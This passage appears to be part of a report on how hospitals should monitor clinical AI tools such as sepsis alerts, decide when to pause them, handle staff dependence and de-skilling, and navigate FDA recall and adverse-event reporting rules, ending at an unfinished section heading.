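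Alert volume is the fastest measure a computer can track, since the count is available every day. Hospitals should divide it by the number of patients. In the 24-hospital data, the raw count a week after the first Covid-19 case was slightly lower than before the pandemic, although the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. A monitor that tracked only the count would have shown nothing unusual. A rise in volume is misleading when patients really are sicker, as in a bad flu season. A drop also matters, because a broken data feed can silence an alert.

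A comparison with last month will miss slow changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. On patients from 2017 to 2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms for every 100 patients. Spread over nearly a decade, that change would not show up from one month to the next, so the hospital also needs a fixed baseline from the year the tool went live.

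Positive predictive value comes closest to showing whether the model is wrong, but it is slow to measure when it is low. Suppose a clinician reviews 50 alerted patients from a model whose usual value is 12%. They should find six with sepsis, but even if nothing has changed, they will find three or fewer about one time in seven by chance. To be reasonably sure that the value has halved, they would need to review about 200 patients, which would take nine days to collect at Michigan's old rate of 22 a day.

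Positive predictive value can also make a model look better or worse than it is. It rises when sepsis becomes more common, even if the model has not improved. It also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues reported 11.4% by one definition and 6.8% by another. The alert itself can raise the value, because the usual research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and a doctor may order both because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of the new version.

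Missed cases are the slowest measure, since staff often recognise them only when reviewing a death or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. They are also the only one of the four that directly detects the failure patients should fear most. A single missed case is weak evidence of a fault in a model that misses 40% or 67% of cases even when working normally. It is much stronger evidence if the logs show that a blood result the model relied on was missing or absurd. Reviews also undercount missed cases, because patients who were never treated for sepsis don't meet the usual definition.

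Staff reports can arrive within the hour, and they worked at Michigan. But while staff notice false alerts, they rarely notice when an alert fails to fire. Reports also stop when staff no longer pay attention to the alerts. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A hospital like that could go weeks without a complaint about a serious new fault. It helps to track how often staff dismiss alerts unread, and to tell people who report a problem what came of it, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend.

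None of these would have caught the changed blood units as quickly as a check on the model's inputs. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital switched record software, because the new software stored the same measurements slightly differently. It also reports that recorded cases of severe sepsis nearly tripled after Medicare changed its sepsis codes and payments. A hospital usually knows in advance when such changes will happen and can watch the model closely that week. Some models do part of this checking themselves. COMPOSER, a sepsis model described by Physician's Weekly, can detect unfamiliar patients and faulty data so that it doesn't raise unsupported alerts.

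The levels below are suggestions, based on judgement, for a hospital whose sepsis alert has modest evidence behind it. The hospital should test them against a year of its own data to see how often they would have been reached when nothing was wrong.

| Measure | Time to respond | Investigate if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 patients | 1 to 2 days | 1.5 times the usual level, or less than half of it | Twice the usual level, and staff can't keep up or chart review finds mostly false alarms |
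| Positive predictive value | 1 to 2 weeks | Down by a third over 200 alerted patients | Down by half over 200 alerted patients |
| Missed cases | Days to months | Any death or emergency transfer from sepsis without an alert | The logs show that wrong or missing data caused the miss |
| Staff reports | Minutes to hours | One credible report | Two wards report the same fault, or staff can't respond safely |
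| Model inputs | Minutes to hours | A result's average jumps after a system change | Units or data are wrong and the alert relies on them |

When data is missing, the sepsis alert may already have stopped firing without the wards knowing. Formally pausing it also lets staff know that it is not monitoring their patients.

Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was 1.6 times its usual level two weeks after the first Covid-19 case and 2.2 times its usual level after three weeks. If Michigan followed the average, these levels would have triggered an investigation in the second week and supported a pause in the third or fourth, about when the committee acted. The hospital would have had an extra week to read charts.

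## Switching a tool off when staff depend on it

Pausing a sepsis alert doesn't return a ward to how it worked before. Suppose nurses used to screen every patient for sepsis at the start of a shift but stopped two years ago because the software did it for them. Pausing the alert would leave the ward with neither the software nor the nurses' screening.

### How dependence builds up

Dependence on a tool usually begins when staff drop a check of their own. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing judgement, describes a novice nurse who puts off reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because "the system did not flag anything". The example is hypothetical but plausible. Over months of quiet shifts, the alert can replace the nurse's own judgement without any manager deciding that it should.

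Managers may cut staffing when an AI tool reduces the workload. For example, many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist and detection held steady, and another evaluation in which the total number of human reads fell by 41%. A clinic that cut its radiologists' hours by that much would need about 70% more human reading on the day it switched the AI off, and it could not hire the radiologists that day.

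Other systems and routines also come to depend on the tool's output. A rapid-response team might begin each round with the ten patients who have the highest sepsis scores. When the scores stop, the team has no list or, worse, an outdated one from the night before.

Skills probably fade more slowly. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills* describes a group of accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The same article cites a survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills to AI. Their worry isn't evidence of skill loss, and the main source of such evidence is a study of colonoscopy.

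### What happened to colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. A randomised trial at the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

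Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A change in the patients or the workload is a more likely alternative. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busy doctors may examine patients more quickly, and the study has no data on how long the examinations took. The detection rate with the AI switched on also fits poorly with the de-skilling explanation. It was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had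 any AI, although randomised trials suggest that the software adds about eight points. The doctors may have become much worse, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some skill.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether randomisation put all the later patients in the group without AI. She also doubts that the result applies to American doctors, whose target for adenoma detection is 35%.

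Other doctors accepted the finding but disagreed about what it meant. In a 2025 reply, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other things. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in the same journal, are more worried about trainees, who may never learn to search the bowel properly. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

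A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

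Both results could be right, because the studies measured performance at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. In Norway, the average procedure in the last phase came four to six months after the average procedure with AI, so the doctors had time to recover. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that de-skilling may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not measurably improve with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

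A hospital that pauses a tool puts its staff in the same position as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study, who worked without AI after a period of using it. The hospital should plan for a dip in performance in the first days, even though the evidence for one is weak and none of it concerns sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of de-skilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy research inconsistent.

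Even doctors who keep all their skills lose the tool's help when it is switched off. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that AI raised adenoma detection at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities.

### What computer outages can teach

Hospitals have far more experience of losing whole computer systems than of losing one AI tool. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect downtime in nearly 1,100 separate services at 759 US hospitals. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify. The study measured which services went down, so it can't show how many patients were harmed in the first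 hours.

The evidence on deaths concerns longer failures. A Parkview Health press release, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, links prolonged downtime of the health record to a 20% increase in 30-day mortality for some patients. The release was announcing a backup system, and the figure covers loss of the entire record, so it should not be applied to a paused sepsis alert. Harm in the first hours after a hospital loses a single tool remains largely unmeasured.

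When the record system fails, everyone on the ward knows within a minute because the screens are blank. A stopped sepsis alert gives no such sign, so staff are much less likely to notice it, although the loss is much smaller.

Hospitals also have downtime procedures, which may include a paper form for sepsis screening that wards can use while a model is paused. These procedures need to work for weeks, because a paused model may easily stay off that long while its owners look for the fault. Hospitals use them for more than 24 days on average after a successful cyberattack, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

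### Is a faulty alert safer on or off?

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 40 sepsis cases a week, and a fault now makes its alert miss 20 of them. Staff would miss 2 of the 20 it still catches if they didn't have the alert.

Switching the alert off means that staff miss those 2 patients each week. Leaving it on does harm in another way. Staff see no alert for the other 20 patients, take the silence as reassurance, and overlook some whom they would otherwise have noticed. If they overlook 10% of the 20 for this reason, that is also 2 patients, and the choices are equally bad. Above 10%, the alert does more harm on than off. In general:

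break-even share = cases that only the tool catches ÷ cases that the tool misses

Staff would miss some of the 20 whether the alert was on or off, so these patients don't affect the comparison. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* makes a similar subtraction for breast screening. AI ruled out 223 scans of women who had cancer, but radiologists had missed 82 of these cancers, so relying on the AI would have led to 141 fewer detections.

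The break-even share moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cases the tool misses | Extra cases staff miss if it is off | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Worse fault | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Milder fault | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Staff are out of practice | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Hand screening finds one of the 2 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| False alerts distract staff from one more case a week | 20 | 1, after subtracting the distraction | 5% |

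In the fourth row, unaided detection has fallen by about a fifth, the same proportion as in the Polish study. Of the 20 cases that the alert still catches, staff would once have caught 18 without it, and now they would catch about 14. A hospital whose staff depend heavily on a tool should therefore tolerate a worse fault before switching it off, at least until a fallback is running, which is a good reason to avoid becoming so dependent.

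Two studies of radiologists differ on how often staff overlook a case because a tool is silent, with one estimate above 10% and the other below. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists chest X-rays with results from a sham AI. When the sham AI wrongly labelled a cancer as normal, the radiologists missed 20.7% to 33.0% of these cases, depending on how the researchers presented the results, compared with 2.7% without AI. An increase of at least 18 percentage points would be a clear reason to switch the alert off, but this one comes from five radiologists and four X-rays, in an experiment where no patient could be harmed.

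In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in routine care at 67 Moscow hospitals. The AI missed 45 brain bleeds, and radiologists who could see its results caught every one. The AI caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. These results suggest that the share is close to zero, which is a reason to leave a tool on. But the radiologists were free to ignore the AI, so some may never have looked at its results. The experts who decided which scans showed a bleed could also see the AI's and the radiologists' opinions, so they were more likely to overlook any bleed that both had missed.

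The share is probably higher for a sepsis alert than in Moscow, because a radiologist has to look at every scan whatever the AI reports, while a nurse with eight patients may not think about sepsis until something prompts her to.

A hospital can estimate what share of unflagged sepsis cases its staff miss because they rely on the tool, but only if it starts before launch. It can first run the alert in silent mode for a few months and review the charts of all sepsis patients. This shows how many cases only the tool would have caught and how often staff miss the cases it doesn't flag. After launch, the hospital repeats the review. If staff used to miss 5% of unflagged cases and now miss 17%, reliance on the tool probably accounts for about 12 percentage points. If the true share were 10%, even 80 unflagged cases would give an estimate accurate only to within about seven points, so a hospital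 can't measure the share on the night of a fault.

It makes sense to pause the alert first and do the sum before the pause reaches its second or third day. Two missed patients a week is one every 84 hours, so a mistaken four-hour pause that staff knew about would lead to one extra missed patient about every 20 times.

### How much to switch off

Switching the tool off completely is right if its output could directly injure someone, as a wrong dose could, or if nobody knows which patients the fault affects. For an alert, silent mode is usually better because it hides the alert from staff but keeps the scores for investigators. It fails if staff can still see and use the scores on another screen, such as a bed manager's.

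Joyce and colleagues include temporary use restrictions in their list of ways to reduce a tool's risks. A restriction suits a fault that affects a group staff can easily recognise, for example when an alert fails only for patients on dialysis or only on scans from one machine. But patients move between wards, and a nurse who looks after patients inside and outside that group may forget which ones the alert still covers.

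A warning label cautions staff but leaves the tool on. There is some evidence that doctors can work with poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave US critical care physicians imperfect recommendations for difficult cases. The physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, while always following the advice would have achieved 31.8%. But they had advice to question, whereas a label on a sepsis alert appears only when the alert fires, so it gives no warning about patients the alert has missed. Labels suit tools whose errors are visible, such as a note-writing assistant that gets drug names wrong, though even then staff stop reading them after a week or so.

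### Starting the fallback and telling each shift

A fallback workflow for sepsis can be simple, but the time it takes is a problem. At each round of observations, the nurse checks a short list of signs and calls a named doctor if a patient has two or more. In a hospital with 300 patients, screening everyone twice a day at three minutes each takes 30 hours of nursing a day, or about four extra nurses on 7.5-hour shifts. If the hospital can't find the extra nurses, it should decide openly which patients to screen first, such as those with recent surgery or weak immune systems. Otherwise each nurse will make that decision alone, and some will fill in all the forms from memory at the end of the shift.

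Everyone who relied on the alert has to know that it is off, because an unannounced shutdown can do more harm than leaving the faulty alert on. Suppose that in the invented example, when the alert is silent, staff overlook 15% of the patients they would otherwise catch, because they assume silence means there is no problem. With the faulty alert on, they miss 3 patients a week. With it off and staff informed, they miss 2. If the hospital switches it off without telling anyone, the alert is silent for all 40 patients and staff miss nearly 8. These are the same 3, the 2 that only the tool caught, and 15% of the other 18.

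Email won't reach a night nurse from an agency. A message has to appear on the screen where the alert would have been, and the nurse in charge should read it out at every handover until the alert returns. It could read:

> The sepsis alert is OFF on all adult wards from 02.35 today. It will not warn you if a patient has sepsis. Screen every patient at each round of observations, using the paper form. If you are worried, call the on-call doctor. We will update you at 08.00.

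Communication about the shutdown usually fails on the second or third day, when staff who were off duty when the tool was switched off return and everyone else assumes they know. Doctors who cover several wards and the rapid-response team are also easy to forget.

### When to stop in phases

Stopping a tool at once is best if the fallback can start within minutes or if every further use could cause serious harm. A phased stop is better if the tool still does more good than harm and the ward can't yet replace it. For example, if a breast screening clinic has cut its radiologists' hours and its AI has become slightly less accurate, the clinic can bring back human readers for the highest-risk women first and switch the AI off as more radiologists become available. An immediate stop would leave scans unread for weeks.

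The same reasoning applies over a few hours. If a hospital can't tell staff on every ward until the morning handover at seven, it could pause the sepsis alert immediately on the wards where staff know and leave it on elsewhere until then. With the numbers above, a ward whose staff haven't been told is safer with the faulty alert than with none. For a planned retirement, staff can screen by hand alongside the tool for two weeks before it is switched off, which gives them practice and shows how many cases they miss.

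Phased shutdowns tend to stall. Hospitals switch the tool off first on the wards where that is easiest, then something more urgent comes up, and a tool that everyone knows is faulty keeps running on the wards where stopping it is hardest. Each phase needs a date, and the clinical owner should have to give written justification for any delay.

### Finding the patients already affected

The search should start from the last time the tool is known to have worked, which may be days before the first complaint. In the example with the changed blood units, that is the moment before the laboratory update. An analyst lists every patient whom the model scored since then, including those who had no alert, and recalculates the scores with correct data. Patients whose result changes need a clinician to look at them, in this order:

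1. patients still in the hospital who should have had an alert and have had no treatment for sepsis;
2. patients who should have had an alert and have gone home or to another hospital, whom someone has to phone the same day;
3. patients who had a false alert and may be getting antibiotics or fluids that they don't need;
4. patients who have died, whose cases the hospital should review for a link to the fault.

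The most common mistake is probably to list only the patients who had an alert, because they are the easiest to find. This leaves out everyone the tool missed. Hospitals can also forget that a wrong score, or a wrong drug name from a note-writing tool, may already be in a discharge letter, which won't change when they correct their own record. Joyce and colleagues advise recording close calls as well as injuries. The manufacturer needs to know about both because it, not the hospital, generally has the duty to recall a device.

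### Watching patients while the tool is off

Deaths are too rare and too variable to show whether a pause is doing harm. In the invented example, the pause costs 2 missed cases a week out of 40, and most of those patients would survive. A hospital can detect problems sooner by tracking how many of the planned manual screens staff complete, how long patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics, and how many patients go to intensive care without anyone having suspected sepsis. If the model is still running in silent mode, a clinician outside the ward team can check each day's highest scores and phone the ward about anyone staff seem to have overlooked.

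A fall in recorded sepsis during a pause may only mean that staff are finding fewer cases. The clinical owner should decide in advance what would change the plan. For instance, if staff complete fewer than 80% of the screens for two days running, the hospital brings in more nurses or turns the alert back on for the wards where it still works.

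## FDA recalls: who starts them, what they require and how long they take

After one hospital switches off a faulty sepsis alert, other hospitals may still be running the same version. The first hospital can't switch off their copies and may not know which hospitals have one. The manufacturer knows, and if the tool is a medical device, a recall is the usual way to tell all of those hospitals what to do.

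A hospital can stop using a tool without a recall, and waiting for one would be unwise because several steps in a recall have no deadline and the others can take weeks.

### How a manufacturer starts a recall

Manufacturers start almost all device recalls, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. The rules for these recalls are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement Policy*, usually known as Part 7, which calls them voluntary. That word is a little misleading, because the FDA can request a recall if a device puts patients at risk and its manufacturer hasn't acted. The FDA reserves such requests for urgent situations, but if the manufacturer refuses, the agency can go to court to seize the device.

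A recall begins when the manufacturer first tells its customers or the public about it, according to the FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022). The message should identify the exact product, briefly explain the hazard, give instructions and offer an easy way to reply. Part 7 suggests telegrams and bold red type, but the 2022 guidance encourages electronic messages. The message goes to the contact the manufacturer has on file, which at a hospital may be the purchasing department. Hospitals would benefit from giving every manufacturer a shared email address that both the tool's clinical owner and the IT analysts read.

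A recall notice for software will usually announce a correction rather than a removal. The FDA's definition of a correction includes destroying a device where it is, and even monitoring patients. Read literally, it would also cover an instruction to delete a sepsis model, because deleting software doesn't move it to another location. The word "correction" in a subject line therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the problem is minor.

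According to the FDA's web page, manufacturers must notify the agency immediately if they believe a product breaks the law, but under Part 7 this is only a request. The enforceable deadline is in Part 806 of the eCFR, *Reports of corrections and removals*. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report to the FDA within 10 working days. The report must describe what went wrong, list any injuries and name every customer that received the device, but the manufacturer doesn't have to admit that the device hurt anyone.

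The 10 days for reporting to the FDA start when the manufacturer begins the correction, not when it discovers the fault. Part 806 sets no limit on how long a manufacturer may take to decide that it needs to act. If a company learns in March that its model misreads a blood result and begins the correction by writing to hospitals on 1 July, a report to the FDA in the second week of July is on time.

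Manufacturers also don't have to report an update that improves a device without reducing a risk to health. In AI software, such improvements are hard to distinguish from reportable corrections. A new version of a sepsis model that misses fewer patients could be an improvement or a correction to a model that missed too many. The manufacturer judges this first, and if it decides not to report a correction, it must keep a written justification, which FDA inspectors can ask to see.

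A model that is already scoring patients wouldn't qualify for another exemption, "stock recovery", even if the vendor runs it in its own cloud. That exemption covers only products that are still under the manufacturer's direct control and haven't been released for sale or use.

### The three recall classes

A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard. It considers whether anyone has already come to harm, which patients are most at risk, and how likely and how serious further harm would be. The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes:

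- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the device is unlikely to cause harm.

A fault that made stroke software miss bleeds might be Class I. One that made a sepsis alert prompt a few unnecessary antibiotic doses might be Class II, and a spelling mistake on a screen might be Class III. Part 806 requires manufacturers to report Class I and II recalls, but only to keep records of Class III recalls.

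A manufacturer can act before the FDA classifies a recall, and the hospital shouldn't wait for the classification either. Staff have to read the recall instructions to learn whether to switch a device off, because the class doesn't determine this. Healthcare Brew's *Recall Roundup* (2026) lists Class I recalls in which Olympus told customers to stop using certain surgical gas units, while Abiomed let hospitals keep using its heart pumps with extra precautions.

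The manufacturer then checks that its customers received the message and acted on it. These checks range from contacting every customer to contacting none. One level in between covers 2% of customers, which is 10 hospitals for a tool used in 500. Part 7 advises manufacturers to write again to customers who don't reply, but a hospital that loses the message could easily go on using the faulty version for a long time.

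| Step in a voluntary recall | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that a fault needs a correction or removal | Manufacturer | None in Part 7 or Part 806 |
| Tell hospitals | Manufacturer | "Promptly" |
| Report a correction made to reduce a health risk | Manufacturer | 10 working days after starting it |
| Follow the instructions | Hospital | "Immediately", as a recommendation |
| Assign a class | FDA | None in Part 7 |
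| Report progress | Manufacturer | Usually every 2 to 4 weeks |
| Close the recall | FDA | When the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts |

### When the FDA orders hospitals to stop

In rare cases, a manufacturer fails to recall a dangerous device and the FDA orders it to act. Section 518(e) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code under *Notification and other remedies*, gives the agency this power. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it orders the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell hospitals and clinicians to stop using it. The company can then have an informal hearing, after which the FDA can withdraw the order or amend it to require a recall.

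Under Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Recall Authority*, the hearing ordinarily takes place within 10 working days of the order, and the FDA announces its decision within 15 working days of the hearing. A contested recall order can therefore take five weeks. Patients don't have to wait that long for protection, because at the start of this process the company must pass on the instruction to stop using the device.

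The legal test is hard to apply to a tool that only gives warnings. Part 810 defines a reasonable probability as "more likely than not". A faulty infusion pump can injure a patient directly, but a sepsis alert that fails to fire does harm only if staff also miss the sepsis, and they will often notice it. Serious harm to any one patient is therefore unlikely, but across several hundred hospitals over a month, serious harm to at least one patient is close to certain. Part 810 doesn't specify which of these probabilities the FDA should use. The second makes more sense for a power meant to protect the public, but a manufacturer fighting an order would surely argue for the first.

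Congress barred the FDA from ordering a device recalled from hospitals if the agency determines that removing it would create a greater health risk than leaving it in use. Part 810 narrows this exception to devices that hospitals can't immediately replace with an equivalent. Hospitals could rarely replace a sepsis model that quickly, because each hospital has to choose a threshold for the new model and test it on its own patients. A tool with strong evidence behind it, on wards that have stopped screening by hand, might therefore qualify for the exception despite a serious fault.

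However, both the statute and Part 810 apply the exception only to the recall order, not to the earlier order that tells hospitals to stop using the device. In principle, a hospital could be told to switch off a tool and learn weeks later that the FDA considers removing it more dangerous than the fault. The FDA has ways to avoid this, since it must give the company a chance to consult with it before issuing the first order and can adapt that order to the circumstances. But only hospitals know how much their wards depend on a tool, so a hospital without a fallback workflow should tell the FDA and the manufacturer at once.

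Under another part of section 518, the FDA can order a manufacturer to repair a device, replace it or refund its price. The hospital pays nothing and can claim back reasonable expenses, though the manufacturer can reduce the refund if the hospital has had the device for a year or more. The FDA must first have reason to believe that the device fell short of the design or manufacturing standards of its time, and that the risk didn't come from careless installation, maintenance or use by someone other than the manufacturer. In the example with the changed blood units, the manufacturer would blame the hospital's laboratory update, and it would probably succeed.

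### What a hospital has to report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), or Part 803, requires hospitals to report some deaths and injuries involving medical devices. If a hospital has information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a patient's death, it must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know the manufacturer. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

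The 10 days start when any of the hospital's medical personnel, including nurses and their supervisors, learns of the event, so the hospital can't wait for its governance committee to discuss the case. The device doesn't have to be the main cause, and mistakes by users count too. A hospital therefore can't leave a death unreported just because its own laboratory changed the units.

If a patient dies of sepsis after the alert failed to fire, the death looks like any other sepsis death, so the hospital may not realise it has something to report until someone reviews the chart. If a doctor, nurse or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute, the hospital doesn't have to report the death but must keep the reasoning on file.

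It is less clear whether a hospital should report the ordinary misses of a mediocre model. Part 803 counts inadequate design among the ways a device can contribute to harm. Under a strict reading, a hospital whose sepsis model misses 40% of cases when working normally might have to consider a report each time one of those patients dies. Few hospitals are likely to do this. A sensible minimum is to report every case in which staff relied on the missing alert or the logs show that the model had wrong or missing data.

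Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but manufacturers must report one within 30 calendar days if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers can report only the malfunctions they know about, so a hospital should tell the manufacturer even when it has no duty to report. It can also send the FDA a voluntary report. A night of false sepsis alerts that injured nobody, for example, may be the best warning other hospitals could get.

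If a hospital takes its full 10 working days to report a serious injury and the manufacturer takes its full 30 calendar days, the FDA hears about the injury around 44 days after hospital staff did. Another rule in Part 803 gives the manufacturer only 5 working days if it learns that the event calls for urgent action to protect the public from substantial harm.

### If a hospital ignores a recall notice

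Under Part 7, a hospital that receives a voluntary recall notice "should immediately carry out the instructions". Part 810 uses similar language for recalls that the FDA has ordered. It uses "shall" for the duties of the company named in the order, so the "should" for hospitals looks deliberate. The order requires the manufacturer to tell hospitals to stop using the tool, but it does not directly bind the hospitals. Neither part sets a penalty for a hospital that keeps using the tool.

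Ignoring the notice is still a serious legal risk because an injured patient can sue. In a negligence case, the court would ask what a reasonable hospital would have done with the information it had, and the patient's lawyer could use the dated notice to show that the hospital had been warned. The hospital could also lose the vendor's indemnity if the indemnity covers only proper use of the tool. A vendor that had sent new instructions would argue that a hospital still following the old ones was misusing it.

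Under section 518, obeying an FDA order does not relieve anyone of liability under federal or state law. A hospital that switched off its sepsis alert as instructed but didn't tell the night shift could still be liable for harm to a patient whom nobody screened.

A hospital may have a good reason not to follow a notice at once, for example if it can't staff the fallback workflow until morning. The clinical owner should then record the reason, the extra precautions and when the tool will be switched off, and tell the manufacturer. If a patient is harmed, a documented delay will be much easier to defend than a failure to read the notice.

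### How many AI devices manufacturers have recalled

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days. The recall count and timing come from an earlier study of the same devices, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

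The 458 days include the time the manufacturer took to sell the device, the time hospitals took to install it, and any period in which it worked properly, so they don't measure the delay between a fault and a recall. If an update broke a device on day 450 and the manufacturer recalled it on day 458, the figure would be 458 days, the same as for a fault that had gone unnoticed since the first day.

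*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 of them had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) found 162 recalls among 878 devices.

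| Study | AI devices | Count | What the count means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | Devices with at least one recall |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | Devices with at least one recall |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182 | Pairs of one FDA recall number and one device |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | Recalls, sorted by cause |

The two largest counts are of recalls, and one device can have many. Dividing 182 by 950 therefore gives nearly one AI device in five, three times the true share of devices recalled in that study. Chen and colleagues also limited their study to devices with 510(k) clearance, the most common route to market, for which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

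It is harder to explain why one team found 43 recalled devices and Lee and colleagues found 60. Lee and colleagues had 47 more devices and about three more months of records. At their own recall rate, the extra devices would account for about three of the 17 additional recalled devices, and the extra months probably account for few of the rest. The two teams probably also matched devices to recall records differently, since matching is difficult when one company sells many products under similar names.

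The share of devices recalled so far also understates the eventual share, because many AI devices are new. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled within a year of clearance and 8.2% within five years. They also report that 43.4% of all recall events happened in the first year, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI, because a recalled scanner with an AI feature counts as a recalled AI device even if the fault was in its power supply. In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. The second figure is more relevant to software that a hospital adds to its own computers. But Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so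 manufacturers have certainly fixed more faults than the recall counts include.

The studies seem to disagree about what causes recalls. Chen and colleagues attribute 75 of the 162 recalls (46%) to software, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices in general, and only 2 to use error. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. Chen and colleagues explain more convincingly why manufacturers recall devices, because they used the cause in each recall record. Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported a particular kind of problem with a device. One device could have several kinds, so a reported usage problem may have had nothing to do with the recall. The causes in the recall records mostly come from the manufacturers, however, and in 37 recalls the manufacturer was still investigating.

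Hospitals also can't rely on public databases for warning before a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's adverse event database or among the safety notices of 18 European countries. Some reports may exist under another product name. The rules also let manufacturers report malfunctions in grouped summaries for 552 of the 903 devices.

A recall can stay open for years. At the end of the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recall events (59.3%) were unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years. A recall can remain open after the fault is fixed, because the FDA closes it only once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts, and the manufacturer may be slow to send the paperwork. A hospital can't tell from the open status whether its own copy is safe, so it has to check the version it is running against the notice.

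### Recalls and missing clinical studies

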